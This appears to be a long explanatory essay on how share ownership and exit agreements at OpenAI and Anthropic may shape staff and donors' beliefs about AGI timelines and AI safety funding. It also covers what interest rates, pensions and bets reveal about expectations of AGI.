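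People don't like to think they are staying only for the money, so an employee with doubts may fall back on the argument that AGI is coming soon anyway and that careful people should build it. This could be true, and many people believed it before they had any shares, but it is also very convenient for anyone waiting for a grant to vest. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" in the company about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead.

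Staff who hold company shares can comfortably believe that AGI is near and will probably go well if the right company builds it. It is much less comfortable to believe that AGI is near and will probably kill everyone, which also implies that the shares will end up worthless. If money distorts what safety staff believe, it should therefore make them underestimate the danger more than it shortens their timelines. Comparing employees' estimates of the risk of catastrophe with those of equally informed outsiders would be a better way to find the distortion than comparing their timelines.

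Shares are only one reason someone might want AGI soon. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei marked the listing by recalling his father, who died of a disease that later became curable. A person who hopes AI will save their parents has a strong reason to want it quickly, even if they own no shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

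Until 2024, OpenAI could use employees' shares to influence what they said after they left. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested. Former employees also feared that OpenAI would exclude them from tender offers, leaving them with equity they couldn't sell.

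Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. He refused to sign and expected to lose equity that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed OpenAI to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It later said that current and former employees would have equal access to tender offers. Kokotajlo therefore didn't have to lose his equity for refusing to sign, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

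His choice is good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but weaker evidence about his timelines. He had reached a median of about 2030 before he worked there, and he could have kept publishing that date if he had signed, because predicting early AGI isn't a criticism of a company trying to build it. A former employee who had signed and thought OpenAI was exaggerating its progress would have had to be more careful, because saying so might well have counted as disparagement.

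The agreements also make it hard to tell why people who left before May 2024 stayed silent. Some may have had no complaints, and others may have been protecting their savings. Since then, silence has been somewhat better evidence that people who left were content, though they still owe the company confidentiality, and those who keep their shares still lose money if they damage the company.

### Leaving before the shares vest

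Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning before any had vested. He told Axios that employees have to stay for six months before any of their stock vests, and he resigned after four, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

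How much he gave up isn't public. If he had a $4 million grant that vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have secured $500,000 of it, but he would still have lost the other $3.5 million by leaving then. So the two months matter less than the headlines suggested, and he gave up more by leaving a company whose shares were about to become much easier to sell.

Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wasn't on a safety team, so he wasn't defending the importance of his own job.

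He still owns shares in OpenAI, but they do little to explain his warning, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary pause might be necessary. He did gain a reputation for integrity that could help his career, and more than 115 million views within about a day, but he probably couldn't have counted on either. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the end of the decade. He is also only one person, and the thousands who stayed didn't give interviews.

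Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger presumably holds shares, and he said this about two months before the listing, when it could have hurt the share price. This suggests that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic can now say such things openly, though a junior one whose first shares vest next month may feel less sure.

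### Shareholders who ask for a slower pace

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter calling for slower development. On 12 September Amodei asked for much the same thing. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

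These appeals for a slower pace count against the view that AI staff simply say whatever raises the value of their shares. A slower pace would delay the products that investors are paying for, and asking for one reminds investors that those products may be dangerous. Signers who hold shares stand to lose money if the appeals succeed. Some may hold none, but most of them probably do hold shares, since the companies grant them so widely.

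But signing the letter is a much smaller sacrifice than Kokotajlo's refusal or Coxon's resignation. A signer keeps their job and shares, and splits the blame with a thousand others. At Anthropic, a signer is also agreeing with the chief executive. Even if every signer worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would make up only about an eighth of the two companies' combined staff, so most of their employees didn't sign. Some may have disagreed with the letter, and others may have worried about their careers.

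A successful slowdown might not cost shareholders much either. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a one-year delay to all of a company's profits lowers its value by about 9%, or roughly $360,000 on a $4 million share grant. A two-year delay lowers it by about 17%, or roughly $690,000. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the company would keep selling its existing models. If every company slowed down together, each would also keep its position relative to the others and could spend less on computing power.

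Someone who plans to hold their shares for a long time might gain from a delay. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy everything, including the shares, and that a delay would reduce it to 10%. Without a delay, a $4 million grant is worth $3.2 million to them. If they discount future money by 10% a year, the grant is worth about $3.27 million with a one-year delay and about $2.97 million with a two-year delay. A purely selfish shareholder could therefore sign a letter asking for one extra year, but not for two unless the second year reduced the risk further.

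Amodei's position is stronger evidence if Anthropic would slow down even when its rivals didn't. The company's statements differ on whether it would. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators, but leaving any slowdown to the industry as a whole. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

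The company's legal structure would allow him to keep that promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to make him hurry. Suppliers may have more influence, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can pay those bills only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

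The appeals also do not weaken the suspicion that money encourages early dates. A request for one or two more years before models become critically capable makes sense only if that point is close. An investor who fully believed Amodei's essay could conclude that Anthropic is about to build the most powerful technology in history and has a responsible person in charge. Two months after he published it, investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had expected.

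## What changes when the donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies?

A safety nonprofit that refuses all money from AI companies can still depend on an AI company's share price if its donors own the shares. Two of the largest donors to AI safety invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's founders and about half of its staff, who receive much of their pay in shares, now plan to give away stock worth many times what the AI safety field spends in a year.

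### Who holds the shares

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, the round valued the company at about $461 million, and Tallinn reportedly didn't expect a profit. He saw the investment as a way to support a developer that prioritized safety. Anthropic was worth more than 3,000 times as much when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Tallinn hasn't disclosed his stake, but Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* reports that it could bring him tens of billions of dollars. A stake of about 1.3% would be worth $20 billion at the listing price.

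Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, took part in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 and haven't said which one. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites two Forbes estimates of the stake, $500 million in November 2025 and later up to 0.8% of the company. At the listing price, 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit.

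Anthropic's seven co-founders own much more. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares, according to the company's filing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the value of that pledge has roughly tripled in eight months. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price.

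The pledge isn't binding. Canelakes (2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*) quotes the filing's description of the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. Even a founder who keeps the promise and gives away 80% would have about $4 billion in shares left at the listing price, which is still a large personal interest in the company.

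Anthropic employees can pledge shares too. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion. If both figures are right, about two thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher match.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns and controls. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. If the share price rose by half, from $83 to $124.50, and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, from about $70 billion to $148 billion.

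### From shares to grants

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing, shortly after a private funding round valued it at $965 billion. On 18 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day of trading at about $97, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion, not counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64.

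Little of this money can reach charities yet, because the lock-up described earlier restricts gifts as well as sales. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Many employees will probably use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity set up to hold donations. The donor gives shares to the charity and can claim a tax deduction straight away. The charity then legally owns the shares, and can sell them without paying capital gains tax and invest the proceeds. Later the donor recommends grants to other charities, and the charity holding the account nearly always makes them.

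The donor can't take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for paying it out of the account. In a given year, more than a third of these accounts in the US make no grants. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the providers that Anthropic works with, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier donors did, though his company gains if they open accounts.

### How much could reach AI safety

The most widely quoted total is TechCrunch's $156 billion, which values the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at about $95 a share. TechCrunch left out the co-founders' pledges and assumed that employees would keep theirs. Canelakes recalculated the total at $87.64 a share and got $144 billion. A few days of trading had changed it by $12 billion, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

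These totals cover giving to every cause, including AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund is meant for research and other work that helps people benefit from AI. Its first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and it may also make payments directly to groups of people, so it could spend very little on safety. The employees' money is more promising for AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, though effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare.

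At $87.64 a share, the employees' pledges and the match are worth about $70 billion. The yearly amount for AI safety depends on how much of that donors choose to spend on it and how quickly they spend it. Nobody has published either figure, so these are illustrations:

| Share for AI safety | Share of that spent each year | Money for AI safety in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $175 million |
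| 20% | 10% | $1.4 billion |
| 50% | 20% | $7 billion |

The middle case alone would more than double the field's funding. If the co-founders also gave away 80% of their shares and divided the money the same way, they would add about $2.4 billion a year. Even the lowest case would provide about as much as Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024.

### Income that follows a share price

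A nonprofit with a budget of $10 million might get 60% of it from donors who each year give away a fixed share of what their Anthropic stock is worth. If the share price halved, the nonprofit would lose $3 million a year. It would also struggle to replace that money, because a fall that large would probably hit other AI companies and their shareholders too.

The more Anthropic stock Moskovitz owns, the more Coefficient Giving's grantees are already exposed to its share price. His foundation, Good Ventures, reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing, which doesn't mention Anthropic by name. If he has another $12 billion in Anthropic shares, they make up 54% of the combined total, and halving the share price would reduce that total by 27%. If he owns only 0.1% of Anthropic, the same fall would reduce the total by about 6%.

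Donors can protect their grantees by selling their shares. Once a donor-advised fund has sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad mix of investments, its grants no longer depend much on the company. But a donor who expects the shares to keep rising has a reason to wait.

It can help for safety budgets to grow with AI. If Anthropic's shares rise because AI is advancing quickly, safety groups get more money when they need it most, and if the shares fall because progress has stalled, the work is less urgent. But the shares can also fall because a rival has overtaken Anthropic. If that rival cared less about safety, the field would lose money just as the danger grew.

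### The effect on timeline beliefs

Donors who own AI shares could shift the field towards expecting AGI sooner, even if none of them cares what grantees believe. According to Transformer, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, but buyers reportedly had trouble finding sellers because many staff thought the company was worth more than $380 billion. Suppose half of the employees who intended to donate had sold everything then, and the other half had kept their shares while the price tripled. The second group, who were more confident about AI, would now control three quarters of the money and so would choose more of the grants.

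Donors who are confident in Anthropic probably often expect AGI soon too, though one belief doesn't require the other. A group that thinks AI progress is about to stall would find it harder to raise money from these donors than it would have when most of the money came from Facebook shares.

Grantees also have a small financial reason to avoid publishing bad news about AI progress. Suppose METR, which measures AI progress, published a result that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%. A donor's $12 billion stake would lose $120 million, and a group that receives 1% of everything the donor gives away would eventually lose $1.2 million. Few publications could move the price that much. METR probably has a much stronger interest in AI remaining important enough to measure, whoever its donors are.

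### The effect on criticism of the company

Most people who worry about these donors worry that safety groups will go easy on Anthropic, which is a separate concern from whether the money influences beliefs about timelines. Two organisations could both expect AGI in 2030, with one helping Anthropic test its models and the other campaigning to shut the company down. Anthropic's shareholders would have no reason to object to either group's timeline, but the second group's campaign would threaten their investment.

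Transformer expects the most benefit to go to groups that test models, do alignment research or write practical rules for companies. It says PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI, whose work implies that Anthropic should slow down or stop, are unlikely to get much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group funding in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

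Employees could make these choices without thinking about their shares. Most people who work at Anthropic presumably believe that a careful company should build advanced AI, and someone who believes that wouldn't fund a campaign to stop it even if they owned no shares. Many effective altruist funders were also reluctant to pay for public campaigns long before this money was available. So if PauseAI gets little money from Anthropic staff, share ownership isn't necessarily the reason.

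The rules for charitable giving also favour research. Donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns, and American law limits how much lobbying charities can do. With Anthropic's match, a long-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares to a research charity directs $4 million to it, but the same gift to a political campaign isn't matched. The campaign would have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, even before accounting for tax.

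Donors still have a conflict of interest after giving their shares away. Moskovitz may gain nothing personally when Anthropic's price rises, but his foundation can pay for more malaria nets and safety research. If a campaign lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, the three sources in TechCrunch's total would have about $14 billion less to give to charity. An entirely unselfish donor could therefore decide that the campaign does more harm than good, and might be slow to notice that this conclusion benefits the company.

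Still, some Anthropic money does support restrictions. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a political fund that supports AI regulation. The company's gifts to Public First Action this year have reached $40 million, up from the $20 million mentioned earlier. By the spring, employees had given about $400,000 to candidates who support such rules. But these rules would also apply to Anthropic's rivals, and a company that already spends heavily on safety may find them easier to follow. A better test would be whether employees fund people who single out Anthropic.

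One critic within effective altruism has proposed a different test. If the worry is right, Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommended binding limits on AI companies would have grown more slowly than average. The first result would show only that the groups depend on the money, and the second could happen because donors sincerely think binding limits are a bad idea. Comparing how a group treats similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI would give more direct evidence of bias.

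### The accusation against METR

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, responded in a post on X, claiming that METR, which Amodei had suggested for the job, was effectively on Anthropic's payroll. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR and the Tarbell Center, which funds AI journalism. On this account, Anthropic's success brings in more money both for frightening articles about AI and for the evaluators who offer a solution. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos wrote about it, and Protos said it hadn't verified the claims.

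Three days later Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner.

Bass is right that a donor can connect a company to its evaluator without the company paying anyone. But his claim that METR and similar groups can't afford to let Anthropic fail is much harder to believe. Moskovitz was funding AI safety with money from Facebook before Anthropic existed, and his foundation reported more than $10 billion of assets. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models for testing. Bass also treats the shares as most of Good Ventures' portfolio, which can't be confirmed from the public filing. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares didn't go to his organisation. That matters less, because a separate nonprofit controlled by the same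 donors could still pay for the same grants.

Bass thinks the money makes safety groups too alarming, while PauseAI's supporters think it makes them too mild. Both could be partly right if donors reward warnings about AI but avoid funding criticism of Anthropic. A group that followed these incentives would say that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the best company to build it, which is close to what many Anthropic employees already believe.

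### What could keep grantees independent

The simplest protection is to refuse the money. METR turns down donations from AI company executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center doesn't accept personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have published no policy on gifts from AI company staff.

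These policies mostly cover companies and their employees, so an early investor such as Moskovitz or Tallinn may still be free to give. Donors can also usually give anonymously through a donor-advised fund, which makes it harder for a charity to know whose money to refuse, although it also makes it harder for the charity to flatter them.

The problem is most serious for groups that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei.

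Putting a grantmaker between the donor and the grantee helps somewhat, because a group that applies to a shared fund doesn't know which donor's opinions to guess at. Coefficient Giving accepts outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy and others offer similar services. These grantmakers still know who their donors are, though, and could lose them by funding a campaign against their employer. If most of these employees follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the field will depend even more on the judgement of one organisation, which has asked new donors to "correct our blind spots".

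The number of donors may matter more. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme, so more than 2,600 people could each decide where to give. A researcher who offends one of them can approach another. They share an employer, and many share friends and advisers, so their decisions won't be fully independent. But some have publicly criticised Anthropic, and a few dozen donors willing to fund its critics could keep a small organisation going.

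Many people in the field remember the collapse of FTX in 2022. Some had left their jobs to start projects with FTX money that disappeared within months. The bankruptcy also led to demands that charities return grants they had already received. Anthropic differs in that it sells a real product and its employees earned their shares legally. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, told Transformer that charities wouldn't have to return donations from these employees even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But charities could still lose donations they were expecting.

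Others think AI profits should pay for AI safety. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a strong critic of effective altruism, said he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff spent their wealth on improving their own industry, which they know better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. A tax on AI companies could fund safety research without letting their shareholders choose the recipients, but governments would then choose them, and governments have their own interests.

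## What would someone who expected AGI soon do with their money?

People who say that AGI is a few years away often keep paying into a pension they won't draw for thirty years. Some sceptics conclude that these people don't believe what they say. The sceptics are relying on revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they do when they have something to lose. People can predict AGI in 2029 without risking any money, but emptying a pension because of the prediction would be expensive if AGI didn't come.

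A choice is good evidence of sincerity only if sincere and insincere people would choose differently. Suppose 80% of people who sincerely expect AGI within five years pay into a pension, and so do 95% of people who only claim to expect it. If you start out thinking a speaker is 50% likely to be sincere, learning that they pay into a pension should lower that only to 46%, while learning that they don't should raise it to 80%. So the strength of this evidence depends on how many sincere believers would save, which depends on what they think AGI will do to the value of money.

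### What AGI could do to savings

Savings are worthless if AGI kills everyone and of little use if it makes everyone rich. But if AGI takes over most jobs and the profits go to people who own shares and machines, savings may be all that a former worker has to live on.

Suppose that in both outcomes where people survive, savings grow three times as much as they would have without AGI. Suppose also that a dollar is half as useful to someone who can spend twice as much.

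| Outcome | What a person can spend, compared with no AGI | Value of a saved dollar, compared with no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing | 0 |
| Abundance | Ten times as much | 0.3 |
| Wages collapse | Half as much | 6 |

Imagine two people who are certain AGI will arrive in 2030. One gives extinction a 15% chance, abundance 60% and a wage collapse 25%, so a saved dollar is worth about 1.7 times as much to her as it would be without AGI. She should save more than someone who never expects AGI. The other gives extinction 60%, abundance 30% and a wage collapse 10%. A saved dollar is worth 0.7 times as much to him as it would be without AGI, so he should save less than someone who never expects it.

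*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a version of the first person's reasoning. In the model, automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households get control of more of them, so people have a reason to build up wealth before the technology arrives.

### The interest-rate argument

If many investors expected AGI soon, their saving and borrowing should affect interest rates. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to estimate when investors expected transformative AI. They started from a standard formula in economics:

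*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The term *ρ* is impatience, which includes the chance of dying before you can spend the money. Finally, *g* is expected economic growth, and *σ* measures how much people dislike having far more to spend at one time than at another.

Growth raises the rate because people who expect to be much richer later would rather spend now than save, so lenders can charge more. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The chance of death also raises the rate. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will die within a year expects to repay only $5 of an interest-free $10 loan due in a year. Borrowing remains attractive to them until the interest rate reaches 100%.

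At the end of 2022, 30-year US government bonds yielded only 1.6% in real terms. Chow and his co-authors calculated how much higher the yield would have been if investors had expected transformative AI. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction, and that otherwise growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
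|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Real interest rates had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive within ten years. Either those investors were right, or anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing or by betting that rates would rise.

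Whether AI goes well hardly affects the predicted interest rate, which depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. In the 45% case, raising the chance of extinction from zero to certainty moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. If the formula holds, interest rates would therefore test timelines rather than optimism about AI.

Some evidence supports both parts of the argument. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version, finds that expectations of higher growth raise long-term real rates. Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on how rates respond to the threat of extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In one, people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

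### Do low rates show that investors expect AGI late?

One commenter on the original post doubted that traders have any probability of transformative AI in mind, in which case prices can't reveal one. Others replied that arguments about AGI are public and that traders have every incentive to consider them. But traders' beliefs affect prices only if they trade on them. Another commenter noted that many employees of the trading firm Jane Street read about AI risk, but the firm doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates.

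Growth might also fail to raise interest rates if most of the gains go to a few people, because everyone else would keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that the rich have more influence on prices, so their wish to spend would matter most. But in a 2026 model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. His 2025 model used different assumptions, and rates rose to 10–16%.

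Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly brought new goods, such as cures for ageing, people might want money later as much as they want it now, and so have less reason to borrow.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates investors earn on these bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner, and yields changed little around the other 13.

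This suggests that bond investors react to news about AI, but in the opposite direction to the one the formula predicts. In a simple version of the formula, the lower rates would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, which seems odd for good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including wealthy investors saving their gains from AI in safe bonds, and can't tell which is right. The sample is also small, with only thirty releases, and leaving out certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant. But if news of faster progress can lower rates, a low rate doesn't show that investors think AGI is far off.

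A high real interest rate doesn't show that investors expect AGI soon, either. By 23 November 2026 the 30-year real rate had doubled to 3.19%, a rise of 1.6 points, according to the German finance site aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026). If expectations of AI explained the whole rise, the 2023 model would imply a little over a 25% chance of transformative AI within about twenty years. But *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) blames fears of inflation and the amount of new government debt. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff* also blames government debt, but rejects inflation as a cause and adds that AI companies are borrowing heavily too. That borrowing could push up rates even if no lender expected AGI soon.

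### When is a pension worth paying into?

Let *p* be the chance that savings will be worthless by the time someone retires, whether because everyone is dead or because nobody needs money. Many employers add to a pension when the employee pays in, which is called a match. If the employer adds *m* dollars for each dollar, and we ignore investment growth and risk aversion, a dollar paid in has an expected value of

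(1 + *m*) × (1 − *p*).

A dollar spent now is worth 1. Without a match, a dollar paid in is worth less than that whenever *p* is above zero. Paying in breaks even when *p* is one third with a 50% match, and when *p* is one half with a full match.

The chance that savings become worthless depends on both how likely AGI is to arrive before retirement and how likely it is to make money useless if it does. Suppose Alma, the imaginary researcher from earlier, puts these chances at 90% and 40%, so her *p* is 36%. Boris puts them at 60% and 90%, so his *p* is 54%. With a full match, Alma should pay into her pension and Boris shouldn't, even though she is more confident that AGI will arrive before retirement.

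Investment growth makes pensions more attractive. At a real rate of 3.19% a year, a dollar grows to about $2.60 over thirty years. Without a match, a saver who doesn't mind whether they spend money now or later would break even at a *p* of about 61%.

Risk aversion also matters, because the first dollars someone has in retirement are much more useful than the last. Suppose a person with no other retirement income would save a fifth of their pay if they were sure of needing it. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, they should still save a ninth when *p* is one half. They should save nothing only if they are certain the money will be useless. So a sincere believer might save less rather than close the account, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

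Jeff Kaufman, the disease-detection researcher, says in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that retirement accounts are less restrictive than people with short timelines tend to assume. He compares a Roth 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, with an ordinary investment account. Savers pay no tax on the Roth 401(k)'s growth, and once they can move the money to a similar individual account, they can withdraw their contributions without tax or penalties. The law also protects the first $1.5 million or so if they go bankrupt, and officials usually don't count the account when deciding who qualifies for means-tested help.

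These are reasons to choose a retirement account over another way of saving, so they don't apply to someone who would rather spend the money. But they weaken the sceptics' test. A person could expect AGI in five years, want some savings in case they are wrong, and keep those savings in a pension because it has the best terms.

### Why doom is hard to bet on

A bet should test someone's beliefs about AGI timelines better than their pension choices do, because it can be tied to a specific date. But someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so the sceptic has to pay first, and the believer repays a larger sum if humanity survives to the agreed date.

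Suppose the sceptic pays $100 now, the bet lasts five years, and both people could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the sceptic gives extinction a 2% chance, any repayment above $124 is a good deal for him. If the believer gives it a 50% chance, any repayment below $243 is a good deal for her. Any repayment between $124 and $243 therefore suits them both.

In practice, that room can disappear. The sceptic is lending money to someone who expects never to repay it and may have spent it all. If he sees a 30% chance that she won't pay even if the world survives, he needs her to promise $177. But if a bank would lend her the same $100 at 8% a year, she would owe it only $147, so she has no reason to accept his terms, and her refusal would be weak evidence about her beliefs.

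The bet is also a poor test of when someone expects AGI to arrive. Someone who expects AGI next year should turn it down if they think AGI will probably go well and they'll need their savings afterwards, while a person who has never heard of AGI should take it if they expect nuclear war. A better test is a bet on something measurable that should happen before AGI, such as whether an AI system will complete a certain task by 2028. The winner can then collect while money is still useful.

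Someone who bets on interest rates doesn't need to find a sceptic willing to pay first. Chow and colleagues suggested betting against long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. A fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years loses about 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so the 1.6-point rise since the end of 2022 would have cut its price by roughly 30%. However, someone betting against the fund would have had to pay four years of interest and inflation adjustments, which would have used up much of the gain. And if government debt caused the rise, they would have made money without being right about AGI.

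For the bet to pay off because of AGI, other investors have to change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the profit. If AI kills everyone before they do, someone who bet correctly gets nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if you expect both a very sudden takeover and investors who are unusually slow to react. But even with a slower takeover, the profit might come too late for some people. One commenter imagined ending up with tens of millions of dollars and three years of normal life left, and doubted that this would tempt many investors.

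### Debt, family and habit

Borrowing avoids the problem of collecting, because the borrower has the money from the start. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to make money useless could borrow now and give the money to AI safety. But short timelines alone don't justify this. Under the constant-chance model used earlier, a five-year median implies about a 13% chance of AGI in the next year. Someone who thinks AGI has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and expects money to keep its value otherwise, has only about a 2% chance each year of not having to repay. Even a mortgage at 3% a year after inflation would be slightly too expensive for them, unless they could do much more good with the money now than later.

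Someone who did want to borrow a lot would run into limits. Banks lend against income and property, and few would give a researcher on $100,000 a year an unsecured loan of $1 million. Debt is also most dangerous if AI takes people's jobs but banks keep operating.

Someone who sincerely expects AGI soon may also have social reasons to manage their money normally. A campaigner who has cashed in her pension may look less trustworthy to the ministers she is trying to persuade. A partner who expects AGI in 2060 has a say in the mortgage, and children will be worse off if a parent's forecast is wrong. Many employers also enrol staff in a pension automatically, so some people may be contributing only because they never opted out.

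People sometimes change their plans when they expect to have less time. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a genetic test gives much more certainty than a forecast of AGI.

### What each choice can show

Whether someone pursues a long degree is probably the best of these tests of their timelines, because the degree loses value in all three outcomes described earlier. It is useless after extinction, unnecessary in a world of abundance and worth little if employers no longer pay for human skill. In the last case savings become more valuable, so someone who drops out of a doctorate and starts saving hard could be acting consistently on a belief that AGI will arrive soon and destroy wages. But a student may stay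 or leave because of leverage rather than when they expect AGI.

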